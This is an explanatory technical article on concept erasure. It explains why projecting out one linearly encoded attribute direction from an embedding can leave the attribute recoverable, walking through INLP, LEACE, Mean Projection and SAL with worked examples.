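# Why removing linearly encoded information can leave other information about the same attribute in embeddings

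## What does it mean to remove an attribute from an embedding?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input such as a word, a biography or a photograph. The model learns these numbers during training, and inputs with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The term also covers a neural network's hidden activations, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. The embeddings in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) have between 768 and 5,376 numbers, and no engineer decides beforehand what any single number should represent.

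Embeddings encode many properties that nobody deliberately put there. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas et al., 2022) gives the example of a laptop, where a good embedding should encode the manufacturer, size and colour. An embedding of a biography may likewise encode the person's profession and gender. Such a property is an attribute once someone has labelled a set of inputs with it. Removing an attribute, which the literature mostly calls "concept erasure", means editing the embeddings so that nobody can predict the attribute from them, while leaving everything else unchanged. For example, removing colour from the laptop embeddings should leave the information about size intact.

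The best-understood edits for removing an attribute from an embedding guarantee only that linear classifiers can't recover it. The attribute can remain in patterns that a more flexible classifier detects.

### Probes, directions and projections

A probe is a classifier trained to predict the attribute from embeddings. Researchers usually train it on part of a labelled set and measure its accuracy on the rest. That accuracy means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies, of which 118,400 belong to professors. A classifier that always answered "professor" would be right about 30% of the time, so 30% accuracy is no evidence that the embeddings contain information about profession.

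A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks a class based on the total. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use squares, products and other combinations of the numbers.

If each embedding has only two numbers, we can plot it as a dot on graph paper, red for one class and blue for the other. A linear probe is then a straight line with (if it works) mostly red dots on one side and mostly blue on the other. The probe classifies a dot by how far it lies along an arrow at right angles to the line, so moving the dot parallel to the line doesn't change the result. We call an arrow of length one a direction. An embedding's score on a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

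An orthogonal projection deletes that score and touches nothing else. On the paper, every dot slides parallel to the arrow until it reaches the line through the origin at right angles to the arrow. For an embedding *x* and a direction *u*, the edited embedding is

*x′* = *x* − (*u* · *x*) *u*

Suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and *x* is (2, 1). The score of *x* on *u* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The component to delete is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves *x′* = (0.8, −0.6). The score of *x′* on *u* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. On the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), the score is −1.6 + 0.6 = −1 before the edit and −0.64 − 0.36 = −1 after it. Both coordinates changed, although the edit removed only the component along *u*, because *u* does not line up with either coordinate axis.

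The same formula works for embeddings of 768 numbers, which can still vary in 767 dimensions afterwards. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) favours orthogonal projections because they distort distances the least. They move each embedding to the nearest point that has no component along the direction the probe uses.

### Three strengths of removal

Suppose a researcher trains one linear probe for gender and projects out its direction. The probe now gives every edited embedding the same score, so it can no longer distinguish gender. This is the weakest sense of removal because it applies only to that probe with its original weights. A new probe trained on the edited embeddings might still predict gender.

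A more demanding standard covers a whole class of probes. *Null It Out* defines embeddings as guarded with respect to a class of classifiers if no classifier in that class can predict the attribute better than the majority baseline. A neural network can still predict the attribute from embeddings that are guarded against every linear classifier, so the claim that an attribute "is gone" has a definite meaning only for a specified class of classifiers.

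Accuracy can miss some of the information an embedding carries about an attribute. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to one class, and the embedding sorts them into two equal groups, where that class makes up 98% of one group and 82% of the other. The best guess is the majority class in both groups, so accuracy stays at 90% even though the groups differ. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) uses a definition that catches such cases. It considers all linear predictors, of the form *b* + *Wx*, where *x* is the embedding, *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of constants, and scores their predictions with a loss, a numerical penalty for being wrong. Linear guardedness holds when no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) in the prediction, such as the one logistic regression minimises. Belrose and colleagues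 prove that this condition holds exactly when all classes have the same mean embedding.

Statistical independence is a still stronger condition, which requires the edited embeddings to have the same distribution in every class, so that no probe of any kind can extract information about the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) tries to match whole class distributions for this purpose, and describes this as a much stronger constraint than matching averages. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains the difference in terms of functions. A linear test looks for a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers that correlates with the attribute, whereas independence means that no function of the embedding correlates with any function of the attribute. Independence therefore implies linear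 guardedness, and linear guardedness implies that any given linear probe will fail, but neither converse holds.

Replacing every embedding with zeros would meet all of these standards, so removal is only interesting when the rest of the embedding must also be preserved. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, include both requirements in their definition. The edited embedding must be independent of the attribute and, among all edited embeddings that are, must keep the most information about the original. They point out that the two requirements can conflict. If the other content correlates with the attribute, keeping all of it leaves a clue to the attribute.

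Guardedness also depends on the population. To take an example from *Null It Out*, a data set may guard gender across many professions while a probe trained only on the nurses still predicts it. Researchers can check only a finite sample. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines guardedness on a finite data set separately and leaves open what it guarantees about the underlying distribution.

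### Information that is there and information a probe can use

Information theory puts numbers on these standards. The mutual information between an embedding *X* and an attribute *Z* is

*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *X*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the attribute, in bits, and *H*(*Z* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who has seen the embedding. It equals zero exactly when the two are independent, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information.

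The trouble lies with the ideal observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate it with intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but to a reader without that computation they are worth almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a family *V* of permitted predictors and define V-information as

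*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Z*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Z*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Z* | *X*)

Here *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Z* | *X*) is the lowest average value of −log *q*(*z* | *x*) that any predictor *q* in the family can reach, where *q*(*z* | *x*) is the probability *q* assigns to the correct label. *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Z*) is the same quantity for predictors without access to the embedding. V-information measures how much the embedding helps the best predictor in the family.

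For example, if an attribute has two equally common values, a predictor without the embedding faces 1 bit of uncertainty. If the best linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the linear V-information is 0.85 bits. If editing the embeddings lowers that probability to 0.5, the linear V-information falls to zero. A neural network trained on the same edited embeddings might still give the correct label a probability of 0.8. Its uncertainty would then be about 0.32 bits, so the V-information for this larger family of predictors would be 0.68 bits.

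With no restriction on the predictive family, V-information equals mutual information. If the embedding and the attribute are independent, it is zero for every family. For a limited family, as Belrose and colleagues note, V-information is a lower bound on mutual information, so mutual information can be positive even when V-information is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about learned representations, where a highly nonlinear encoding can combine high total information with low usable information. In the worst case that Belrose and colleagues consider, an embedding could encode an attribute cryptographically, so that no feasible probe could recover the attribute even though the embedding still depends on it.

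Processing can raise V-information, even though it can never raise mutual information. For example, decrypting a message makes it useful to a reader who could do nothing with the encrypted version. Embeddings are usually processed further, so information that a linear probe cannot use at one layer of a network might become usable at a later one.

### Why people remove attributes

Much of the work started from fairness. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives the example of an organisation that builds a résumé-screening system and wants a candidate's gender not to affect the hiring decision. How thorough the removal must be depends on which model uses the embedding afterwards. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues designed their edit for embeddings that feed a linear classifier, and they warn that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the attribute. They add that a classifier's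 blindness to gender correlates with better results on the usual fairness measures but does not guarantee them.

Privacy requires a stricter standard of removal. A company may want to share embeddings with its customers without revealing the gender or race of the people behind the data. The customers choose the probe, and may choose a powerful one, so some risk remains unless the embeddings are independent of those attributes.

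Other researchers remove attributes to find out what a model relies on. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues erase an attribute such as part of speech from a network's activations, let the network finish its computation, and measure how much its predictions worsen. The reasoning, as Belrose and colleagues explain it, is that a model can use an attribute only if its hidden states have significant mutual information with it. But if the predictions don't worsen, the model may not need the attribute, or it may be using information the edit left behind. A drop in performance is also weak evidence if the edit destroyed unrelated content.

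### Two data sets that recur

Many of the experiments use the same two sources of embeddings. One is GloVe, which assigns each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence around it. For *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues scored the 150,000 most common words along the direction from the vector for "she" to the vector for "he". They labelled the 7,500 words at the "he" end male-biased, the 7,500 at the "she" end female-biased, and 7,500 with scores close to zero neutral. The three classes are equal in size, so the majority baseline is one third. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* uses only the male-biased and female-biased words, so its baseline is near one half, and it rescales every vector to length one. Saillenfest and Lemberger use a three-label version with 21,996 words.

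These labels come from the embeddings themselves. A word is labeled male-biased based on where its vector lies along one direction, so "gender" in this data set is linearly readable by construction. The labels describe words' associations, not any person's gender.

The labels in Bias in Bios come from outside the embedding. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for English lines in which a name is followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns in the text, which gives a binary label they call a simplification. The median biography is 72 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The original task is to predict the occupation from everything after the first sentence. For "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse. She graduated from Lehigh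 University", the classifier receives only the text from "She" onwards. They also prepared a "scrubbed" version without first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms".

Work on erasure typically turns each biography into a single vector, often with the language model BERT, and tries to remove gender while keeping profession. This tests selectivity because some of the occupations are heavily male or heavily female. The collection varies slightly between papers, so small differences in published accuracy call for some caution. *Null It Out* has 393,423 biographies because some had disappeared from the web, while Saillenfest and Lemberger report 399,423.

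### Two kinds of remainder

The remainder is the information about the attribute that is still in the embedding after an edit. Some of it may be linear. After the edit deletes the direction that one probe used, the classes may still have different average scores along another direction, which a new linear probe can find. This is why iterative nullspace projection, the method of *Null It Out*, repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction. One can check for a linear remainder by training another linear probe on the edited embeddings and comparing its accuracy with the majority baseline.

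The remainder may also be nonlinear, and only this kind can persist once linear guardedness holds. A nonlinear probe can use linear patterns too, so its success points to a nonlinear remainder only if linear probes have already failed on the same embeddings. Avitan and colleagues distinguish the signal in the class means from the signal in the class covariances, which describe how each class spreads around its mean. On the graph paper, the red dots might cluster near the centre while the blue dots scatter widely around the same point. The averages coincide and no straight line helps, but a circle around the centre would separate most of the red dots from most of the blue.

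## Why can a second direction still predict the attribute after the first is projected out?

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove gender from word embeddings by deleting a single direction. They worked with word2vec embeddings, vectors of 300 numbers learned from Google News articles, in which "nurse" and "receptionist" were closer to "she" and "captain" was closer to "he". To find that direction, they chose ten pairs of words, including she/he, woman/man and Mary/John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences weren't parallel, partly because words have other meanings ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb), so they used the one direction that accounted for most of the variation among them.

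They then projected this direction out of every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the result to length one, which kept the word's score on that direction at zero. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", kept their gender component. They also made each neutral word equally distant from both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

The edit worked well by the measure they had chosen. They generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and asked ten crowd workers to rate each one. A majority of the workers judged 19% of the analogies to be gender stereotypes before the edit and 6% after it. The original embeddings completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited ones with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity barely changed.

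Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained in the edited embeddings. They labelled words male-biased or female-biased by projecting their original embeddings onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", left out words like "mother", and tried to recover these labels from the edited embeddings. In one test, they used k-means, which doesn't use labels, to split the 500 most biased words of each kind into two clusters. The clusters matched the labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 88.88% of the time, compared with 98.25% before the edit.

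The results were similar for a second method, which retrains GloVe so that most of the gender information collects in the last coordinate, and then drops that coordinate. The classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy, down from 98.65%.

Gonen and Goldberg argue that a second direction can still predict the attribute because the edit barely changes words' positions relative to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that projecting out a direction changes the distance between two embeddings by no more than the difference between their scores on that direction. Two words with the same female bias therefore stay exactly as far apart as they were, at least until the rescaling.

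The clustering is better evidence than the classifier that a second *direction* predicts gender. K-means assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, and the boundary between two centres is flat, like the straight line on the graph paper. So a linear rule matched the labels for 92.5% of those words, although these were the 1,000 most biased words and therefore probably the easiest. The classifier's 88.88% accuracy doesn't settle the question because Gonen and Goldberg used a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial kernel, which is a nonlinear probe.

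### What a projection leaves of the mean difference

Let *d* be the mean difference, the vector from the average embedding of one class to the average embedding of the other, and let *w* be the direction to delete. The projection applies the same linear formula to every embedding, so it changes the class averages by that formula too. After the edit, the mean difference is

*d′* = *d* − (*w* · *d*) *w*

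Let *d* be the difference between the two classes' mean embeddings, and let *d′* be what remains of *d* after the direction *w* is projected out. This remainder is zero only if *d* is parallel to *w*. Otherwise the classes still have different means, so linear guardedness fails, and *d′* gives a second direction along which their average scores differ. The length of *d′* is the length of *d* times the sine of the angle between *w* and *d*, so half of the mean difference remains at 30 degrees and about 17% at 10 degrees.

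The formula applies to any direction *w*, including the gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues built from ten hand-picked pairs of words. Their procedure does not ensure that this direction matches the mean difference between thousands of male-biased and female-biased words. Removing the exact he–she difference, which defines Gonen and Goldberg's labels, would not generally remove the whole mean difference either, because words that score high on one direction tend to score high or low on others as well. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". The mean difference has a component along every direction that varies with the he–she score, and projecting out the he–she direction removes only one of those components.

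One might expect a trained classifier to fix this, since training finds the direction that predicts the attribute best. But the best direction for prediction is usually not the mean difference. A classifier fitted by least squares (that is, by minimising the squared error of its predictions) points along

*w* ∝ Σ<sup>−1</sup> *d*

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies within the classes and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy directions, and it also lets the classifier use one coordinate to cancel noise in another. Both adjustments improve prediction, and both can turn *w* away from *d*.

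*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes the same effect in language model activations. Suppose a model represents a statement's truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature then adds noise to every statement's score on the truth direction. A classifier can reduce this noise by tilting its weights away from the feature's direction, but the weights then no longer point along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression, which many researchers use for linear probes, also learns the direction Σ<sup>−1</sup>*d* if the classes have equal covariances and there is unlimited data.

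Their experiments suggest that the tilt can be large in practice. They took activations of false statements, added a vector meant to make the language model treat the statements as true, and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as for true statements). In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about the locations of cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. These similar scores don't prove that the two directions coincide in the larger model, but the gap in the smaller model would be hard to explain if they coincided there.

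An SVM can miss the mean difference for a separate reason. As Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, an SVM maximizes the gap between the classes, so if a gap exists, only the points along its edges determine the direction. Rearranging the points deep inside each class can therefore move the class means without changing the SVM's weights.

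The least-squares direction is parallel to *d* when multiplying *d* by Σ only stretches or shrinks it (that is, when *d* is an eigenvector of Σ). The simplest case is when the points spread equally in all directions around each class mean. With hundreds of coordinates of unequal variance, the two directions would be exactly parallel only by coincidence.

Sampling error also leaves a smaller remainder, because even a method that targets the mean difference has to estimate it from a finite sample and will miss slightly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the squared length of the remaining difference as roughly (*m* − 1) / (*n* *p* (1 − *p*)), where *m* is the number of dimensions, *n* is the number of examples and *p* is the share of them in one class, in units that make the variance within classes equal to 1. For 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples split evenly between the classes, that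 is about 0.31, so the class means would still differ by a little over half a standard deviation.

### Two noisy copies of the attribute

A two-number embedding is enough to see all of this happen. Let the attribute *z* be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the embedding be

*x* = (*z* + *e*₁, *z* + *e*₂)

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent noise with mean zero and variances of 1 and 4. Each coordinate is a copy of the attribute, and the second copy is noisier. The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the mean difference is (2, 2).

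The least-squares direction divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance of the noise in that coordinate, which gives a multiple of (1, 1/4), or equivalently of (4, 1). The score on (4, 1) is

4(*z* + *e*₁) + (*z* + *e*₂) = 5*z* + 4*e*₁ + *e*₂

The part that depends on *z* has variance 25 and the noise has variance 16 × 1 + 4 = 20, so the correlation with *z* is 5/√45, or about 0.75. No other direction has a higher correlation.

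Now project that direction out. Only the perpendicular direction (1, −4) is left, and the score on it is

(*z* + *e*₁) − 4(*z* + *e*₂) = −3*z* + *e*₁ − 4*e*₂

The signal has variance 9 and the noise has variance 1 + 64 = 65, so the correlation has magnitude 3/√74, or about 0.35. It is negative, but a classifier can reverse the sign. If the noise is normally distributed, the first direction predicts *z* correctly 87% of the time and the second about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

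The leftover formula gives the same answer. The angle between (4, 1) and (2, 2) is about 31 degrees, and *d′* is about (−0.35, 1.41), which points along the surviving perpendicular direction and is about half as long as *d*. That direction subtracts one copy of the attribute from the other with unequal weights, so the attribute doesn't cancel.

If the two noise variances are equal, say both 1, the least-squares direction is (1, 1), which is parallel to the mean difference. The perpendicular direction is (1, −1), and the score on it is *e*₁ − *e*₂, because *z* cancels.

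Both versions of the example store the attribute exactly twice, but a single projection removes every trace of it only in the version where the classifier's direction is parallel to the mean difference. Redundancy by itself therefore can't explain why a second direction still predicts the attribute.

A second direction can even appear when only one coordinate is related to the attribute. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed variables, *S* and *N*. The label is the sign of *S*, and the embedding is (*S* + *aN*, *N*) for some number *a*. The second coordinate is noise and can't predict the label on its own, but subtracting *a* times this coordinate from the first recovers *S* exactly. The least-squares direction is therefore along (1, −*a*), whereas the mean difference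 is along (1, 0).

Deleting (1, −*a*) leaves the direction (*a*, 1), and the score on it is *aS* + (1 + *a*²)*N*, which still contains *S*. Jin and colleagues work out how much of the label's variance the best linear predictor can explain from what remains:

*R*² = (2/π) *a*² / (*a*² + (1 + *a*²)²)

The squared correlation is 2/π, or 0.64, before the edit. After the edit, it drops to 0.13 when *a* = 1 (a correlation of 0.36, almost the same as in the example with two copies) and to 0.006 when *a* = 0.1. So a second direction exists for every nonzero *a*, but when the tilt is small it may be too weak to detect in a finite sample.

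Redundancy does matter for a cruder edit, deleting one coordinate. If we delete the first copy in the original example, the second copy is unchanged and correlates with *z* at 1/√5, or about 0.45. Projecting out the learned direction leaves a lower correlation, 0.35, because it also removes some of the signal in the second copy.

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, ran a test of this kind on a Dutch version of BERT that they trained from scratch on books containing about 26 million words. They collected the model's 768-number embeddings for words such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen) in running text. They trained linear SVMs to tell the male words from the female ones, and tested them on words not used in training. With all 768 coordinates, accuracy was above 92%. The most informative coordinate, number 211, gave more than 77% by itself. When they dropped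 that coordinate and trained on the other 767, accuracy was still above 92%.

Klein and colleagues conclude that this BERT has no single "gender unit", and the numbers support that conclusion. But they deleted one coordinate and left the rest intact, so the numbers don't show what would remain after projecting out a learned direction. The SVM trained on all the coordinates can use hundreds of them at once, and deleting its direction would alter every coordinate it uses.

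### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, deals with a second direction by deleting it too and then looking for a third. (The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.) For an attribute with two classes it goes as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings, and call the direction of its weights *w*₁.
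2. Project *w*₁ out of every embedding.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings, call its direction *w*₂, and project that out as well.
4. Repeat until a new classifier can't beat the majority baseline, or for a number of rounds chosen in advance.

If the attribute has more than two classes, the classifier has a weight vector for each class, and each round deletes all the directions that these vectors span.

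Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones because of how a linear classifier is trained. Its weights start at zero, and each step adds some multiple of a training embedding, so the final weights are a weighted sum of training embeddings. In the second round, every training embedding has already lost its component along *w*₁, so their weighted sum, *w*₂, is perpendicular to *w*₁. The same argument applies in later rounds to all the directions found so far. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for convex losses, given that the weights start at zero.

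Because of this property, deleting *w*₂ can't bring back any of *w*₁, the order of the deletions doesn't matter, and all the rounds together amount to one orthogonal projection. With two classes, *n* rounds remove at most *n* dimensions. In practice, Ravfogel and colleagues collect the directions and recompute the combined projection each time, because multiplying the separate projections together would let rounding errors build up. Recomputing also gives a valid projection when the directions aren't perfectly perpendicular.

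In the example with two noisy copies, INLP would find (4, 1) in the first round and (1, −4) in the second. Removing both directions would erase the attribute along with everything else, because the embedding has only two dimensions. An embedding of 300 numbers can lose two dimensions and still keep most of its other information.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on their GloVe set of male-biased, female-biased and neutral words, holding back 30% of the words for the final test. They ran 35 rounds, training a linear SVM in each to separate the three groups. Before the edit, a linear SVM distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy fell to 49.3%, about the same as guessing between the two groups, so the linear signal had effectively gone.

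Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the overlap between the clusters and the gender groups fell from 100% to 0.31%. Gonen and Goldberg had found a very different result after the edit of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The words' neighbourhoods changed less. For a list of professions, the correlation between each word's original gender bias and the bias of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

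To test whether INLP does better only because it deletes more directions, Ravfogel and colleagues stopped it after ten rounds and compared it with deleting ten hand-picked directions, the differences between the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. A linear classifier recovered gender with 54.4% accuracy after INLP and 80.7% after deleting the hand-picked directions. Because the classifier was linear, this is also the most direct evidence that deleting hand-picked directions leaves linearly encoded gender information behind.

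The comparison favours INLP somewhat, because its classifiers trained on the same kind of labels that the test used, while the word pairs were chosen without those labels in mind. Still, the result is what the leftover formula predicts. Ten fixed directions remove only the part of the mean difference that lies within their span. In INLP, each new classifier trains on what the earlier rounds left, so it can detect any mean difference that survived them. Ravfogel and colleagues take the result to mean that the embeddings encode gender in many subtle ways that people would struggle to think of, and they speak of "dozens to hundreds" of gender directions.

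The early rounds of projection remove most of the gender information that a linear probe can find. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the GloVe experiment with only the male-biased and female-biased words, linear accuracy fell to 50.5% after 14 rounds. With the neutral words included, where chance is one third, it fell to 39.9% after 6 rounds and 34.9% after 12. By that measure, more than half of the original 35 rounds removed directions after a linear probe could no longer find gender in the embeddings.

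## Can a single edit remove every linear trace?

A single edit can achieve linear guardedness by making the class means equal, because linear guardedness depends only on those means. INLP never uses the means directly, so it searches for one predictive direction after another. The guarantee from equal means covers convex losses but not accuracy, and it holds exactly only on the data used to fit the edit.

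### Why equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- The embeddings are linearly guarded.
- All classes have the same mean embedding.
- Every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the label of every class (1 for its members, 0 for everything else).

With two classes, one of which makes up a share *p* of the data, the covariances between the coordinates and the label form the vector *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, where *d* is the difference between the class means. So the covariances are all zero exactly when the two classes have the same mean.

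Equal means imply linear guardedness because of Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so scattering predictions around their average cannot lower the expected value of a convex loss. For example, if the loss is squared error and the target is 1, predictions of 0 and 2 each have a loss of 1, but their average, 1, has a loss of 0.

Now take any linear predictor *b* + *Wx* and any convex loss *L*. Within class *z*, whose mean embedding is *μ*<sub>z</sub>, Jensen's inequality gives

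average of *L*(*b* + *Wx*, *z*) ≥ *L*(*b* + *Wμ*<sub>z</sub>, *z*)

If every class has the same mean *μ*, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant guess *b* + *Wμ*. Averaging over the classes shows that the predictor does no better than this guess, and so no better than the best constant guess.

To prove the converse, we need only one convex loss for which some linear predictor beats the best constant guess whenever the means differ. Belrose and colleagues use cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises. With two classes, the best constant guess gives every input the probability *p*. At that guess, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is the average of (*p* − *z*)*x*, which equals −*p*(1 − *p*)*d*. If *d* isn't zero, shifting the weights slightly towards *d* lowers the loss below that of the constant guess. The proof for more classes works the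 same way.

So if logistic regression can't beat a constant guess with unlimited data, no linear predictor can beat one under any other convex loss.

### Deriving LEACE

Suppose an edit has the form *r*(*x*) = *Ax* + *c*, where *A* is a matrix and *c* is a constant vector. It turns the mean difference *d* into *Ad*, so it guards a binary attribute exactly when *Ad* = 0. This requires removing only one dimension. With *k* classes, the differences between the means span at most *k* − 1 dimensions, just as two points lie on a line and three points lie in a plane. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT, using 18 tags, their edit removed 17 dimensions.

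Many matrices satisfy *Ad* = 0, including the one that turns every embedding into zeros. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the edit that satisfies it with the smallest average squared distance between the original and edited embeddings. Let *μ* be the mean of all the embeddings and let Σ now be their overall covariance matrix, with both classes pooled. For a binary attribute, the edit has three steps:

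1. Subtract *μ* and multiply by Σ<sup>−1/2</sup>. This "whitens" the embeddings, so that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates.
2. Project out the whitened mean difference, Σ<sup>−1/2</sup>*d*, with an ordinary orthogonal projection.
3. Multiply by Σ<sup>1/2</sup> to undo the whitening, and add *μ* back.

In one line, with *P* as the orthogonal projection *onto* the whitened mean difference,

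*r*(*x*) = *x* − Σ<sup>1/2</sup> *P* Σ<sup>−1/2</sup> (*x* − *μ*)

With more than two classes, *P* projects onto the space spanned by all the whitened differences between the class means. For a binary attribute, multiplying out the matrices gives

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *s*(*x*) *d*, where *s*(*x*) = *d*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>(*x* − *μ*) / *d*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*d*

The score *s*(*x*) is measured along Σ<sup>−1</sup>*d*, the least-squares direction. Pooling the classes changes the length of this vector but not its direction. LEACE therefore measures the attribute along the direction that predicts it best, then subtracts along the mean difference. A round of INLP with a least-squares classifier both measures and subtracts along the predictive direction, so part of the mean difference can remain.

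LEACE chooses its projection in whitened coordinates, but the projection is also the smallest edit in the original ones because each coordinate poses a separate problem. To make the class means equal, the edit must subtract from coordinate *i* a linear score whose class means differ by *d*<sub>i</sub>. The smallest such edit uses the score with the least variance, which is *d*<sub>i</sub> times *s*(*x*). Since no coordinate's solution depends on the others, the answer stays the same if the total weights some coordinates more than others. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product.

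### Why an oblique projection changes less

In the example with two noisy copies of the attribute, the mean difference is (2, 2) and the least-squares direction is (4, 1). LEACE subtracts the same quantity from both coordinates:

0.8*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ = *z* + 0.8*e*₁ + 0.2*e*₂

This is a weighted average of the two copies, and the cleaner copy gets four times the weight because its noise has a quarter of the variance. The edited embedding is

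(0.2(*e*₁ − *e*₂), −0.8(*e*₁ − *e*₂))

The attribute cancels out, leaving only noise. Projecting out (4, 1), as the first round of INLP does, left a correlation of 0.35 with the attribute.

An orthogonal projection along the mean difference would also erase the attribute here. It subtracts the plain average, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, from both coordinates. Because the plain average contains more noise, this moves the embeddings further than LEACE does, with an average squared change of 4.5 compared with 3.6.

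An orthogonal projection is the smallest possible move onto a given subspace. Guardedness requires the edit to send *d* to zero but doesn't specify which subspace the edited points should lie in, so LEACE can use one that suits the data.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with an embedding whose first coordinate is a coin flip, +1 or −1, unrelated to the attribute. The attribute is also +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is the sum of the flip and the attribute. An orthogonal projection has to set the second coordinate to zero, which moves the embedding by an average squared distance of 2. The oblique projection replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first. This keeps the coin flip's contribution, so the average squared distance is only 1.

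Oblique projections can make some embeddings longer, which orthogonal projections never do. Belrose and colleagues found that repeated LEACE edits made the activations of some language models grow without limit, and they fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection. The blend still guards the attribute, because any weighted average of two matrices that send *d* to zero also sends *d* to zero.

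If the label of every embedding is known when the edit is applied, "Oracle LEACE" can make an even smaller edit by shifting each class by a constant so that its mean matches the overall mean. In the two-copies example, it subtracts *z* from both coordinates, an edit of size 2, and leaves the noise unchanged. LEACE needs labels only for fitting, so it also works on new, unlabelled inputs.

### Mean Projection, SAL and R-LACE

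Other researchers had arrived at similar edits through different reasoning before the theorem explained why they work. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed Mean Projection, which projects embeddings orthogonally along the difference between class means. They chose the mean because it is one of the most characteristic features of a distribution, so equal means should make two classes hard to tell apart. On the GloVe set with male-biased, female-biased and neutral words, two projections reduced linear accuracy to 34.14%, close to the one-third expected by chance.

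*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which starts from the table of covariances between embedding coordinates and labels. SAL uses a singular value decomposition of this table to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the attribute, then projects out the top few. If a binary attribute is coded as a single number, the table has one column, parallel to the difference between the class means, so SAL is identical to Mean Projection. For any number of classes, the theorem guarantees linear guardedness if SAL removes every direction with nonzero covariance.

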